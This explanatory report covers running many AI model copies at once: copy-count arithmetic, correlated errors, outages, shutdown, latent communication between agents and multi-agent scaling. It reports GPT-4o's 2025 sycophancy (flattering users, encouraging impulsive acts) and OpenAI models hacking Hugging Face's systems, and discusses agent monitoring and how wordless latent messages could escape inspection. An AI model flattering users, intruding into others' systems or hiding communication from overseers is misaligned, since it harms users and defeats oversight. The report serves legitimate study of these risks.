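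Developers did not undo a larger share of their changes, which is some evidence against a sudden loss of quality. But this measure would miss faults nobody had noticed yet, and the number of pull requests is a poor measure of how useful the changes were.

Timed experiments with programmers give mixed results too. He and colleagues cite randomised trials in which people with AI tools finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster, and a field study in which experienced open-source developers were 19 per cent slower with AI. The field study shows that a tool that writes much faster than its user can still slow the user down, because someone has to explain the task, wait for the result and check it. All these studies timed people working with AI, so they do not show how long an agent would take alone.

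## What follows when the same model runs everywhere at once?

A faster model saves little time on a task that has to wait for tests or reviewers. Running more copies can still get more work done, because people with separate tasks don't have to wait for one another. The developer trains the model once and then needs only more chips to serve more people. But when many people rely on one model, a single fault or decision can affect them all.

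### Counting the copies

The number of copies a site can run depends mainly on how much arithmetic its chips can do:

copies = (C × u) / (2 × A × r)

C is the number of operations the chips could perform per second at full speed, and u is their *utilisation*, the share of that capacity that goes into useful arithmetic. A is the number of active weights, those the model uses for each token, and r is the number of tokens each copy writes per second. The formula contains a 2 because each active weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token.

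Suppose a site draws 10 gigawatts and could perform 2 × 10²² operations per second. With a utilisation of 10 per cent, 4 trillion active weights and 100 tokens per second for each copy, the result is:

copies = (2 × 10²² × 0.1) / (2 × 4 × 10¹² × 100) = 2.5 million

Each of these copies is one reply in progress, and many share the same chips. The site has 4 million chips, based on NVIDIA's estimate of 2.5 kilowatts per chip. If each group of 40 chips holds the model's weights, there are 100,000 groups, and each has to produce 25 replies at once.

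These groups also show why utilisation can be so low. At 100 tokens per second, a group has 10 milliseconds per token. If memory is as fast as Rubin's and each weight takes up one byte, reading the weights takes about 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for all 25 replies takes only 1 millisecond. The chips spend much of the remaining time exchanging results.

The number of copies changes greatly with the assumptions, above all with the size of the model:

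| Assumption changed | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 million |
| Utilisation of 30% instead of 10% | 7.5 million |
| 10 tokens per second for each copy instead of 100 | 25 million |
| 49 billion active weights, as in DeepSeek V4 Pro, instead of 4 trillion | about 200 million |

The formula counts only arithmetic. Each reply also needs memory for its attention cache, so long conversations could reduce all of these numbers.

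Some researchers estimate how many "digital workers" a company could deploy by dividing its computing power by that of a brain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* applies this method with 10¹⁵ operations per second for a brain and 10²⁵ operations a day for OpenAI, which gives about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI's own estimate of the number of workers is far higher.

For the 10-gigawatt site, the brain method gives 2 million workers at 10 per cent utilisation, close to the 2.5 million copies. This is a coincidence, because a model with 4 trillion active weights needs 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second to write 100 tokens a second, which is close to the figure for a brain. DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about a hundredth as many. Neither calculation measures how much of a person's job a copy can do, and Epoch AI warns that current systems cannot do many of the tasks that people can.

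AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid progress in AI, predicts that a leading company will run about a million copies of a model by the end of 2027, each at 500 words per second. This would take 6 per cent of the company's computing power, mostly on specialised chips. Together the copies would write about 670 million tokens per second, compared with 250 million at the 10-gigawatt site. The forecasters describe each copy's speed as 50 times that of human thought. They assume that people think at 10 words per second, a rate that nobody has measured and that is nearly four times as fast as a narrator speaks.

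Running more copies of a model does not require more training. In an example from Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, a developer uses 10²⁶ operations to train a model and another 10²⁶ to run it. By doubling only the computation used to run the model, the developer can run twice as many copies and get twice the output with 1.5 times the total computation, as long as there is enough separate work for the extra copies.

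### How many copies do people use?

OpenAI announced in 2026 that its models had more than a billion active users, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says it has more than 1 billion active users*. If a model spent ten minutes a week writing for each of a billion users, about a million copies would be busy on average, because a week has 10,080 minutes. The 10-gigawatt site could serve all these users even if peak demand reached 2.5 times the average.

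Reported traffic gives a similar order of magnitude. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI* reported that the company's API, which lets other companies' programs use its models, processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or 250 million a second. Writing that many would take 2.5 million copies, each producing 100 tokens a second. However, the total probably includes text that the models read. If nine tenths of the tokens were input, the output would equal that of only 250,000 copies writing at that speed.

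Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If they all wrote 100 tokens per second without a break, they would use 1.2 per cent of the hypothetical site's capacity. The real requirement could be much smaller. If they wrote only 3 per cent of the time, like the agent in the earlier program-repair example, only about 1,000 copies would need to be writing at any moment.

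A user can reach the model wherever there is a network connection, however many other people are using it. A surgeon can advise one patient at a time, while a hosted model can take part in millions of conversations at once. These conversations need little network capacity. If 2.5 million copies each sent about 4,000 bits of plain text per second, they would produce 10 gigabits per second in total, which one company's internet connection could carry.

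A hosted model needs a working connection. If a hospital's internet fails, a surgeon can still operate, but staff who rely on the model lose all of its help at once.

### When copies make the same mistake

Suppose a doctor at each of 1,000 hospitals answers the same question about a drug, with a 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If their mistakes are independent, about 10 doctors will get it wrong, and it would be very unusual for 30 to do so. If all the hospitals instead rely on one model that has the same error rate and always gives the same answer, there is a 99 per cent chance that none gets it wrong and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do.

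The average number of mistakes is 10 in both cases, but a single bad answer can do far more damage when everyone receives it. Errors are *correlated* when a mistake by one person or system makes it more likely that another will get the same question wrong. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the number of mistakes typically lies from its average, is:

SD = √(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

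Here N is the number of hospitals, p is the chance of a mistake at each, and ρ is the correlation between mistakes at any two of them.

| Correlation | Average number of mistakes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 70 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

Even a weak correlation makes the standard deviation ten times as large. Doctors' mistakes are correlated too, because many doctors learn from the same textbooks, but doctors differ more in training and experience than two copies of a model with identical weights.

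Copies of a model can give different answers because the software usually picks each token partly at random. But taking a majority vote among copies is a poor check when the model tends towards a particular mistake. If each copy has a 70 per cent chance of giving the same wrong answer, the majority of three copies will be wrong 78 per cent of the time.

A hospital could consult several different models instead, but these also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues examined test results from hundreds of models. They took the questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. If a question has four options and both models pick a wrong one at random, they agree a third of the time.

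In a set of results for 71 models, two related versions of Llama gave the same wrong answer to 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on over 99 per cent, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Models with shared characteristics tended to agree more often, and so did more accurate models. A customer who chooses two of the best models may therefore get less protection against errors than the models' separate accuracy scores suggest.

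*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* reports similar results from 2024 for a test with ten options per question. All 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. Those questions may simply have been hard, but on a typical one, well over half the models also chose the same wrong answer. The most popular wrong option's share varied roughly evenly between 23 and 100 per cent. If the models had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, that share would typically have been about 23 per cent.

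Such tests can exaggerate how often models make the same mistakes if some of the official answers are wrong, because good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. An attractive wrong option can also mislead people as well as models. The results are strong evidence that models often agree when a test marks them wrong, but weaker evidence that they share misconceptions that people would not have.

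A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

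At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, which the researchers take as a sign that the group "knows" most of the answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random on four-option questions would be right 98.7 per cent of the time. The vote is more informative, although the weaker models probably lowered its score. Nobody can be sure in advance which single model will do best on new questions.

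### One update for every user

A company can also change the behaviour of all its copies within days. OpenAI did this by accident in April 2025, when an update made its model GPT-4o *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*.

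The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that one of them rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had rated with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

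In OpenAI's tests before the launch, the model did well on standard sets of questions, and a small group of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor safeguard because the model's fault was that it pleased people too much.

A small test can also miss rare harms. If an update seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has less than a 10 per cent chance of including a single case. Among 500 million users, the same update would seriously harm about 5,000.

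OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, complaints and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, the company changed the *system prompt*, the instructions that the software places before every conversation. This reduced the harm quickly without changing the weights. On Monday, OpenAI began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

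Copying the file would take up little of that day. OpenAI says it needed the time to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. It still removed an unwanted behaviour from every copy far faster than anyone could retrain thousands of surgeons who had all learned the same wrong technique.

The software developer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to the report a company publishes after an outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. GPT-4o had already received several other major updates in the year since its launch, so its users were used to the model changing without any action on their part.

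OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and to let volunteers try some updates first. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A volunteer trial limits how many people a bad update can reach, but it may not reveal a fault that most volunteers enjoy at first.

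### When the service fails

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours. Downdetector, a website that collects fault reports, received more than 340,000 about ChatGPT alone. This was the largest ChatGPT outage by that measure in over a year. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* describes disruption to 15 parts of ChatGPT, including login, search and voice. Users in more than 70 countries reported problems with at least one of the services, according to Gândul's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini și Grok au avut probleme*.

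Most users never report a fault, so these reports do not measure how many people lost access. Even 340,000 is about 0.03 per cent of a billion users.

None of the companies blamed its model for the outage. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error prevented some users from reaching ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, starting at 7:43 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI applied a fix 34 minutes later, but its status page later recorded another period of errors. Anthropic attributed the problems with Claude to its infrastructure. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to other companies that use it. Grok had the longest confirmed outage, at 3 hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

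No one has confirmed a common cause. The outages may have coincided by chance, or the companies may share some equipment or supplier that they haven't identified publicly.

This matters to customers who pay for a second service as a backup. Suppose two services are each unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. A single shared three-hour fault would far exceed that. Cursor, a programming tool that can use models from several companies, still had problems on 3 September and attributed them to the faults at Grok and Claude.

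Switching to another model from the same company may not help either. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic reported errors in five named Claude models and others. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) recorded 1 hour and 18 minutes of disruption, although Anthropic deployed a fix within 18 minutes. The models have different weights, but users reach them through the same website and API.

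A hospital could keep a smaller model on its own computers for such occasions. That model would work without an internet connection and would change only when the hospital installed a new version. It would probably be less capable, and the hospital would have to maintain it.

### Stopping a model

A provider can stop every copy it hosts, because all requests go through its systems. It can refuse new requests, end replies in progress and shut down the programs that run the model. If another company hosts the model too, as one does for Cursor's Composer 2, the provider needs that company's cooperation to stop those copies.

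A halt can also be partial. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a pause in tool use for its most capable models. A model without tools can still write text, but it can't browse the web or run programs. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had already paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

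Somebody first has to notice that something is wrong. Mint reports that Anthropic's software checks every action by the agents on its internal platform before the agent carries it out. According to Mint, the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, of which the software had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in a month. Another system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, but only about 50 of these reach a person.

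A billion decisions a month are about 370 per second. If people took ten minutes to notice a problem the software had missed and stop the agents, the agents would make more than 220,000 further decisions in that time. Most would probably be harmless, but stopping the agents would not undo the rest. Messages they had already sent would not be recalled, and programs they had started on other people's computers might keep running.

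Deliberately stopping a widely used model would also affect customers much as an outage would, and OpenAI says that more than two million businesses use its models. The more people depend on a model, the more harm a fault can do, but the harder it may be for the company to decide to switch the model off. Providers could reduce this conflict by keeping an older version ready, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, though this only helps if the older version does not have the same fault.

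None of these controls work on a model whose weights the developer has published. For example, someone with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could download the 1.6 terabytes of DeepSeek V4 Pro in under four hours and run it on as few as six Rubin chips. If DeepSeek later found a dangerous fault, it could remove the file from its website and publish a corrected version, but it could not delete the copies others had saved or make anyone install the correction.

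People who run their own copy of a model from published weights avoid some of the problems with hosted models. An outage at the developer doesn't affect them, and their copy doesn't change unless they install an update. Because the developer doesn't control these copies, it also cannot stop someone from using one to cause harm. A government could order companies to stop hosting the model, which would limit its use at large sites, but a private copy on a few machines would be much harder to find.

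Theft would have a similar effect, so developers limit how fast data can leave their sites, which makes stealing the weights slower.

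## Do copies have to communicate in words?

Most AI agents today communicate by text. One agent writes a plan or report, and the software adds it to the next agent's input. At 100 tokens per second, about 4 characters per token and 1 bit per character, a copy can write about 400 bits of useful information per second. That is 40 times a person's 10 bits per second, but it uses almost none of the 800 gigabits per second that one network port can carry.

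Even 400 bits per second is too high an estimate, because agents write a lot of reasoning that they never send. At its highest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 takes over ten minutes to produce the 500-token reply. That reply contains about 2,000 bits, so an agent waiting for it receives about 3 bits per second. A person who thought for eight minutes and then spoke the same reply aloud would be just as fast.

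Researchers have tried to let copies exchange *internal values*, the numbers a model calculates as it processes text, without first turning them into words.

### Reading is faster than writing

Agents that exchange text spend far more time writing it than reading it. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) timed two small models on one chip. Reading 332 tokens took 32 milliseconds and writing 80 took 1,312 milliseconds, so the models read about 170 times as fast as they wrote.

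Copies read much faster than they write, so one copy can quickly share a message with many others. If a copy spends 10 seconds writing a 1,000-token report, a thousand others can each read it in a fraction of a second. A person can also address a thousand people at once, but a report of that length would take nearly five minutes to hear.

Collecting messages from many copies is harder. If a thousand copies each send a 1,000-token report to one coordinator, the coordinator has to read a million tokens. That takes almost three minutes at the 5,900 tokens per second estimated earlier for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and many models cannot fit that much text in their context window.

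### What an attention cache holds

Agents could send several kinds of internal values, and *Beyond tokens* (2026) ranks them by how much information they contain. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input, contain the least because they include none of the agent's calculations. Hidden states, the lists that one layer passes to the next, include intermediate results. The attention cache contains the most because it also holds the data a model uses to refer back to earlier tokens.

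Suppose a model reads "The surgeon put down the scalpel because it was blunt". When it reaches "it", it has to work out which earlier word is meant. Each layer has already calculated two lists of numbers for every earlier token. The *key* helps the layer decide whether the token is relevant, and the *value* holds what the token contributes if it is. For "it", the layer calculates a third list, the *query*, and compares it with every key to give each token a share:

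share of token j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q · k_i / √d)

Here q is the query, k_j is the key of token j, d is the number of entries in a key, and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. The shares add up to 1. The layer then multiplies each token's value by its share and adds the results. If "scalpel" gets a share of 0.8, its value makes up most of the total.

The attention cache stores these keys and values for all earlier tokens. Each token takes up 144 kibibytes, or about 1.2 million bits, in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026, *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack*). The model has 36 layers, and each stores 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value, at 2 bytes per number.

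A token takes up about 32 bits as plain text, so its cache is some 37,000 times larger. The cache for 1,000 tokens would still cross an 800-gigabit-per-second data-centre connection in 1.5 milliseconds, while writing those tokens at 100 per second takes ten seconds.

A second copy of the same model can use the first copy's cache directly. *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains that what a model writes next depends on the keys and values stored in the cache, not on the words they came from. The software can therefore join one copy's cache to another's, layer by layer, and the second copy continues as if it had read the text itself. It also has to renumber the tokens so that the combined cache forms one continuous sequence.

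Passing internal values directly does not work between different models. They may have different numbers of layers, and even two models of the same shape can use the same unit for different purposes. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines systems in which a trained link converts the sender's internal values into values the receiver can use. The weights of both models stay fixed.

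### Translating between different models

Fu and colleagues' method, Cache-to-Cache, uses such a link. Both models read the same question. At each layer, a small network called a fuser combines their caches and adds the result to the receiver's cache. The researchers trained the fuser on 500,000 examples to improve the receiver's predictions.

In one experiment, the receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights, and the sender was the similarly small Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table gives average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

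| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after further training | 41.5% |
| Receiver with a written message from the sender | 42.6% |
| Fuser, with the receiver's own model as sender | 46.4% |
| Fuser, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender | 48.0% |

The fuser beat written messages by 5.4 points. It was also faster, taking 445 milliseconds per question on one test, compared with 1,596 for text.

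However, most of the improvement did not depend on the sender being a different model. The fuser raised accuracy by 11 points, and 9.5 of those remained when the sender and receiver were the same model. Fu and colleagues take the other 1.5 points as evidence that a different model contributes something extra. The comparison with text also gives the fuser an advantage, because the models that exchanged written messages had no comparable training.

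In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested a released fuser for two larger models, using facts that only the sender had. The receiver answered about 23 per cent of the questions correctly, about the same as with a cache from a different question. When they put the facts into the receiver's prompt as text, it answered almost all of the questions correctly.

One likely reason is that Cache-to-Cache matches the two caches token by token, so both models have to read the same text. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, call this unsuitable for agents, which usually have different information. Their own link sends a summary of what the receiver lacks, and in early experiments it was 8.5 times faster than text. When both models had the same text, a 13-megabyte version of this link could be more accurate than a 956-megabyte Cache-to-Cache link.

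### Thinking without words

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, removed words from the agents' reasoning as well as their messages. Their system, LatentMAS, runs copies of one model as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. At each step, the software feeds the numbers from the planner's final layer back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, usually for a few dozen steps. It then passes the planner's whole cache to the critic, which works the same way. Only the solver writes text. The method requires no training.

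On average, LatentMAS was 2.8 per cent more accurate than similar teams that exchanged text, and four times as fast. The next table shows Qwen3-8B's results on a mathematics competition.

| | Problems solved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 50.0% | 421 s |
| Team using text | 53.3% | 2,808 s |
| LatentMAS | 56.7% | 688 s |

The competition has only 30 problems, so the two teams' scores differ by one problem. LatentMAS was much faster than the text team, but it still took 63 per cent longer than a single copy.

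A team might do better than one copy simply because of the instructions that go with the roles. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, tested this by keeping all the instructions in the cache and leaving out the wordless steps. They averaged accuracy over seven sets of tasks:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Role instructions, no messages | 79.2% | 81.6% |
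| Role instructions and written messages | 80.6% | 83.0% |
| LatentMAS | 72.9% | 64.2% |

The instructions alone improved performance. Written messages improved it a little more, while wordless ones made it worse. On one set of programming tasks, Qwen3-8B with LatentMAS scored 29.9 per cent, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported 80.5 per cent for the same model.

Much of Qwen3-8B's loss of accuracy came from the step meant to convert the final layer's numbers into suitable inputs. This conversion is almost exact in Qwen3-4B but poor in Qwen3-8B. Skipping it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 81.5 per cent, about the same as with no messages. Replacing every wordless input with zeros gave 82.6 per cent, which was higher than with the real messages.

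Yang and colleagues ran their main comparison only once, with 20 wordless steps per copy, while Zou and colleagues found that 40 to 80 steps worked best for a larger model. But Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 79.5 per cent with one step to 64.3 per cent with 80.

### Does the receiver use the message?

Cheng and colleagues also showed that an attention cache can carry exact facts, by testing LatentMAS with information the receiver could not get elsewhere. They gave the sender four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word, and asked the receiver which name belonged to a given word. With the sender's cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a similar cache that lacked the answer, it was right about 24 per cent of the time, roughly what guessing among four names would give.

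Sending fewer layers greatly weakened the effect. KVComm, which sent only 11 of the model's 36 layers in this test, raised accuracy by about 9 points compared with a cache from the wrong question. With LatentMAS, the difference was 89 points.

The cache's content mattered much less when the receiver could solve the problem alone. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68 per cent whether it had the right cache or one from a different problem. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but using one from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver seems to have benefited from having a normal cache in front of its own text, whatever the cache was about.

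A second copy also uses extra computing power, which the receiver could have spent on its own reasoning. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) therefore compared the sender's message with one the receiver produced for itself using the same amount of computing power. On school mathematics, Qwen3-4B did 2 points better with its own message, a difference that could be chance. On harder mathematics, Qwen3-8B did 10 points better with the sender's message, but this test had only 40 problems and one run, and the advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 20 points. So it is unclear how often a wordless message from another copy is worth the computing power it takes.

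The evidence is more favourable when researchers train the connection for a particular task. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that removing or swapping such messages changed the receiver's answers as predicted. The timing of a message could matter more than the number of exchanges. Agents with separate evidence did best when they worked alone and exchanged results once, late on, much like sites that synchronise infrequently during training. They needed two exchanges when one agent's work depended on an earlier message from the other.

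### Sending only what the receiver needs

Sending a whole cache becomes impractical when agents read long documents. In an experiment by Rossi and colleagues, three copies each read at least 40,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles, and a fourth had to combine what they found. A typical question asked for the highest elevation in each of the five largest American states.

For Qwen3-8B, the caches for 120,000 tokens take up 17.7 gigabytes, which an 800-gigabit connection could deliver in about 0.2 seconds. But the fourth copy's context window is the bottleneck, because all 120,000 tokens would then be in its input, leaving too little room for an answer.

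In CacheBack, a method from Rossi and colleagues, the receiver sends its question to the other copies. Each copy measures which parts of its text receive the most attention from the words of the question, and sends only those parts. When the copies sent a quarter of their material, Qwen3-8B answered 55.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 40.7 per cent when they wrote reports. The median time fell from 612 to 192 seconds, with 50 questions running at once on eight chips.

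Other model families gained between 7 and 21 points. Choosing the right material was essential. When the researchers kept only a sixteenth of the material and used an unrelated question to select which parts to keep, accuracy fell from 46 to 23 per cent.

This is the strongest result so far for an alternative to written reports, but it is weaker evidence that internal values are better than words. Most of the internal values CacheBack selects from come from the articles, so the sender could send those tokens' ID numbers and let the receiver process them again. It would need to send internal values only for the wordless steps. Rossi and colleagues found that this made the messages 75 times smaller. CacheBack therefore works much like sending quotations, which a copy can select faster than it can write a summary. A fairer test of internal values would compare them with the same quotations sent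 as text.

### Do more bits carry more meaning?

Zou and colleagues calculate that one wordless step in Qwen3-8B can be as expressive as 377 tokens. This is an estimate of capacity and gives little indication of how much the receiver can use.

A model calculates its attention cache from a text and its weights. An identical copy already has the weights, so it could recreate the cache from the text. As with gradients, the cache's 1.2 million bits per token add no information to the few bits in the text. Sending the cache saves the receiver from having to read the text, which is the fast part of the exchange. When Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the sender's made-up facts as text, it also answered every question correctly.

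When an agent writes about its own work, it leaves things out. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) calls text a lossy compression of an agent's internal state. Suppose a model gives one antibiotic a probability of 55 per cent and another 45 per cent. If it names only the first antibiotic, the reader doesn't learn how close the decision was. The model could include the percentages, but every extra detail takes time to write.

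Leaving things out can also help, because choosing a token removes small errors, much as rounding to 0 or 1 does in a digital circuit. If a slight distortion lowers the probability of the right token from 90 to 85 per cent, the model will usually still choose it, and the next step gets the same input as it would have without the distortion. A wordless step passes the distortion on, and a distortion that grew by 1 per cent at each step would more than double over 80 steps.

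Qwen3-4B's gradual decline fits this explanation but does not prove it. Yang and colleagues also trained a simple program to identify the subfield of a science question from the planner's internal values. With Qwen3-8B, the program's score rose from 44 to 62 out of 100 when it could use the values behind 20 written tokens instead of one. With more wordless steps, its score fell from 47 to 23, so the additional values made the subfield harder to identify, at least for this program.

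### Who can read the messages?

If agents exchange text, people can search the record after an accident, and software can check a message before the next agent acts on it. If they exchange lists of internal values instead, both tasks require special tools.

Readable text still has limits as a safeguard. A model's explanation may omit what determined its answer, and agents could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Agents can also write far more text than people can read. The 10-gigawatt site described earlier could write 250 million tokens per second, enough to keep 50 million people reading without a break. Software has to do most of the checking, so much of the benefit of text is that other programs can read it too.

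Internal values are closer to the computation, but current tools may recover only part of what they contain. The program that Yang and colleagues trained scored 89 out of 100 at telling whether a question was about physics, chemistry or biology from the planner's first internal values. After 20 wordless steps, the score was 62. An inspector with such a tool might learn that two agents were discussing chemistry, but not what they planned to do. A low score does not prove that the details are missing, because a better tool might reveal more.

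Mistakes can also be harder to trace. When Cheng and colleagues gave the receiver a cache with the wrong set of names and words, about 64 per cent of its answers followed the wrong set. If the facts had been sent as text, anyone reading the message could have seen that they belonged to another question.

Researchers who develop and test these methods disagree about some of the risks. Fu and colleagues suggested that exchanging caches could improve privacy because agents would reveal less text. Rossi and colleagues warned in 2026 that such messages are not guaranteed to be confidential, since they are calculated from the sender's private material. Yang and colleagues want to keep monitoring, external evaluation and human oversight for systems that use internal values, particularly where safety is critical.

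Some of these systems could be made easier to inspect. LatentMAS has a debug mode that produces text from the wordless steps, but the model generates this text too, and it may leave out something important. CacheBack could keep an exact record of the passages it selected if it sent them as tokens. People could then read those passages, but not the wordless steps that went with them.

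## When do many agents achieve more than one?

A thousand copies of a model, each working on a separate task, get about a thousand times as much done as one copy. If they all work on the same task, some have to wait for others' results, and they all lose time deciding who does what. Faster messages shorten these delays but don't remove them.

### How much time can a team save?

Suppose a task would take one agent 100 hours. Ninety of them go on work that any number of agents could share, and ten on steps that have to follow one another. A thousand agents could get through the shared work in about five minutes, but the other steps would still take ten hours. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up:

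S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

N is the number of agents and p is the share of the work they can divide. With p = 0.9 and N = 1,000, the speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or 9.9, and it stays below 10 even with a million agents.

The formula assumes that coordination takes no time. Suppose instead that one agent has to brief all the others, read their reports and combine the results, which takes six minutes for each of them. Six minutes is a thousandth of the original 100 hours, so c = 0.001 in the extended formula:

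S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N + c × (N − 1))

| Agents | Speed-up with free coordination | Speed-up at six minutes per extra agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.9 |

The best team has about √(p / c) = 30 agents. In a team of 1,000, the coordinator spends 100 hours coordinating the others, and the task takes 110 hours, which is longer than one agent would need alone.

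If coordination took 3.6 seconds per agent instead of six minutes, the best team would have 300 agents and a speed-up of 9.4. Dividing the work better would help more. If the agents could share nine of the ten sequential hours, a team of 31 would reach a speed-up of 13.9 even if coordination still took six minutes per agent. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) also argues that dividing tasks better helps more than adding agents, though in its version of the law the speed-up never falls as the team grows.

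Software managers have long known that a team can be too large. Fred Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late project makes it later. Newcomers need briefing, and the number of pairs who may have to talk grows much faster than the team, from 435 pairs among 30 people to 499,500 among 1,000.

A large team is more useful when the project grows with it, a point known as Gustafson's law. If a project has 1,000 times as much divisible work but still only ten hours of sequential steps, 1,000 agents that spend no time coordinating finish it in 100 hours. One agent would need about ten years. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies both laws to people who supervise agents. It treats new decisions that need human thought as the part that agents cannot share, so adding agents lets a person take on more routine work but does not speed up those decisions.

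### Controlled tests of agent teams

Amdahl's law predicts the results of real agent teams fairly well, at least as an upper limit. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five identical agents on programming projects with 20 subtasks each. In the most divisible projects, 18 subtasks were independent of one another, compared with 10 in the intermediate projects and 4 in the most sequential. For five agents, Amdahl's law allows speed-ups of about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 respectively.

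When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the median speed-up was 1.36, and teams gained most on the most divisible projects. When the agents chose their own subtasks, the median fell to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced each other's finished work and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

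Part of this difference arises because the researchers already knew which subtasks depended on which, while in a real project somebody has to find out. Fixed assignments also made the teams wait longer for their slowest member. On the most sequential projects, teams with assigned subtasks used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and were only 1.13 times as fast on average.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, measured the quality of the results instead of the speed. It compared one agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using the same tools and instructions throughout. The agents worked separately in the first kind of team, debated in the second, reported to a coordinator in the third, and both debated and reported to a coordinator in the fourth. With up to nine models, this made 260 combinations. The table shows changes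 relative to one agent's success rate.

| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
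| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

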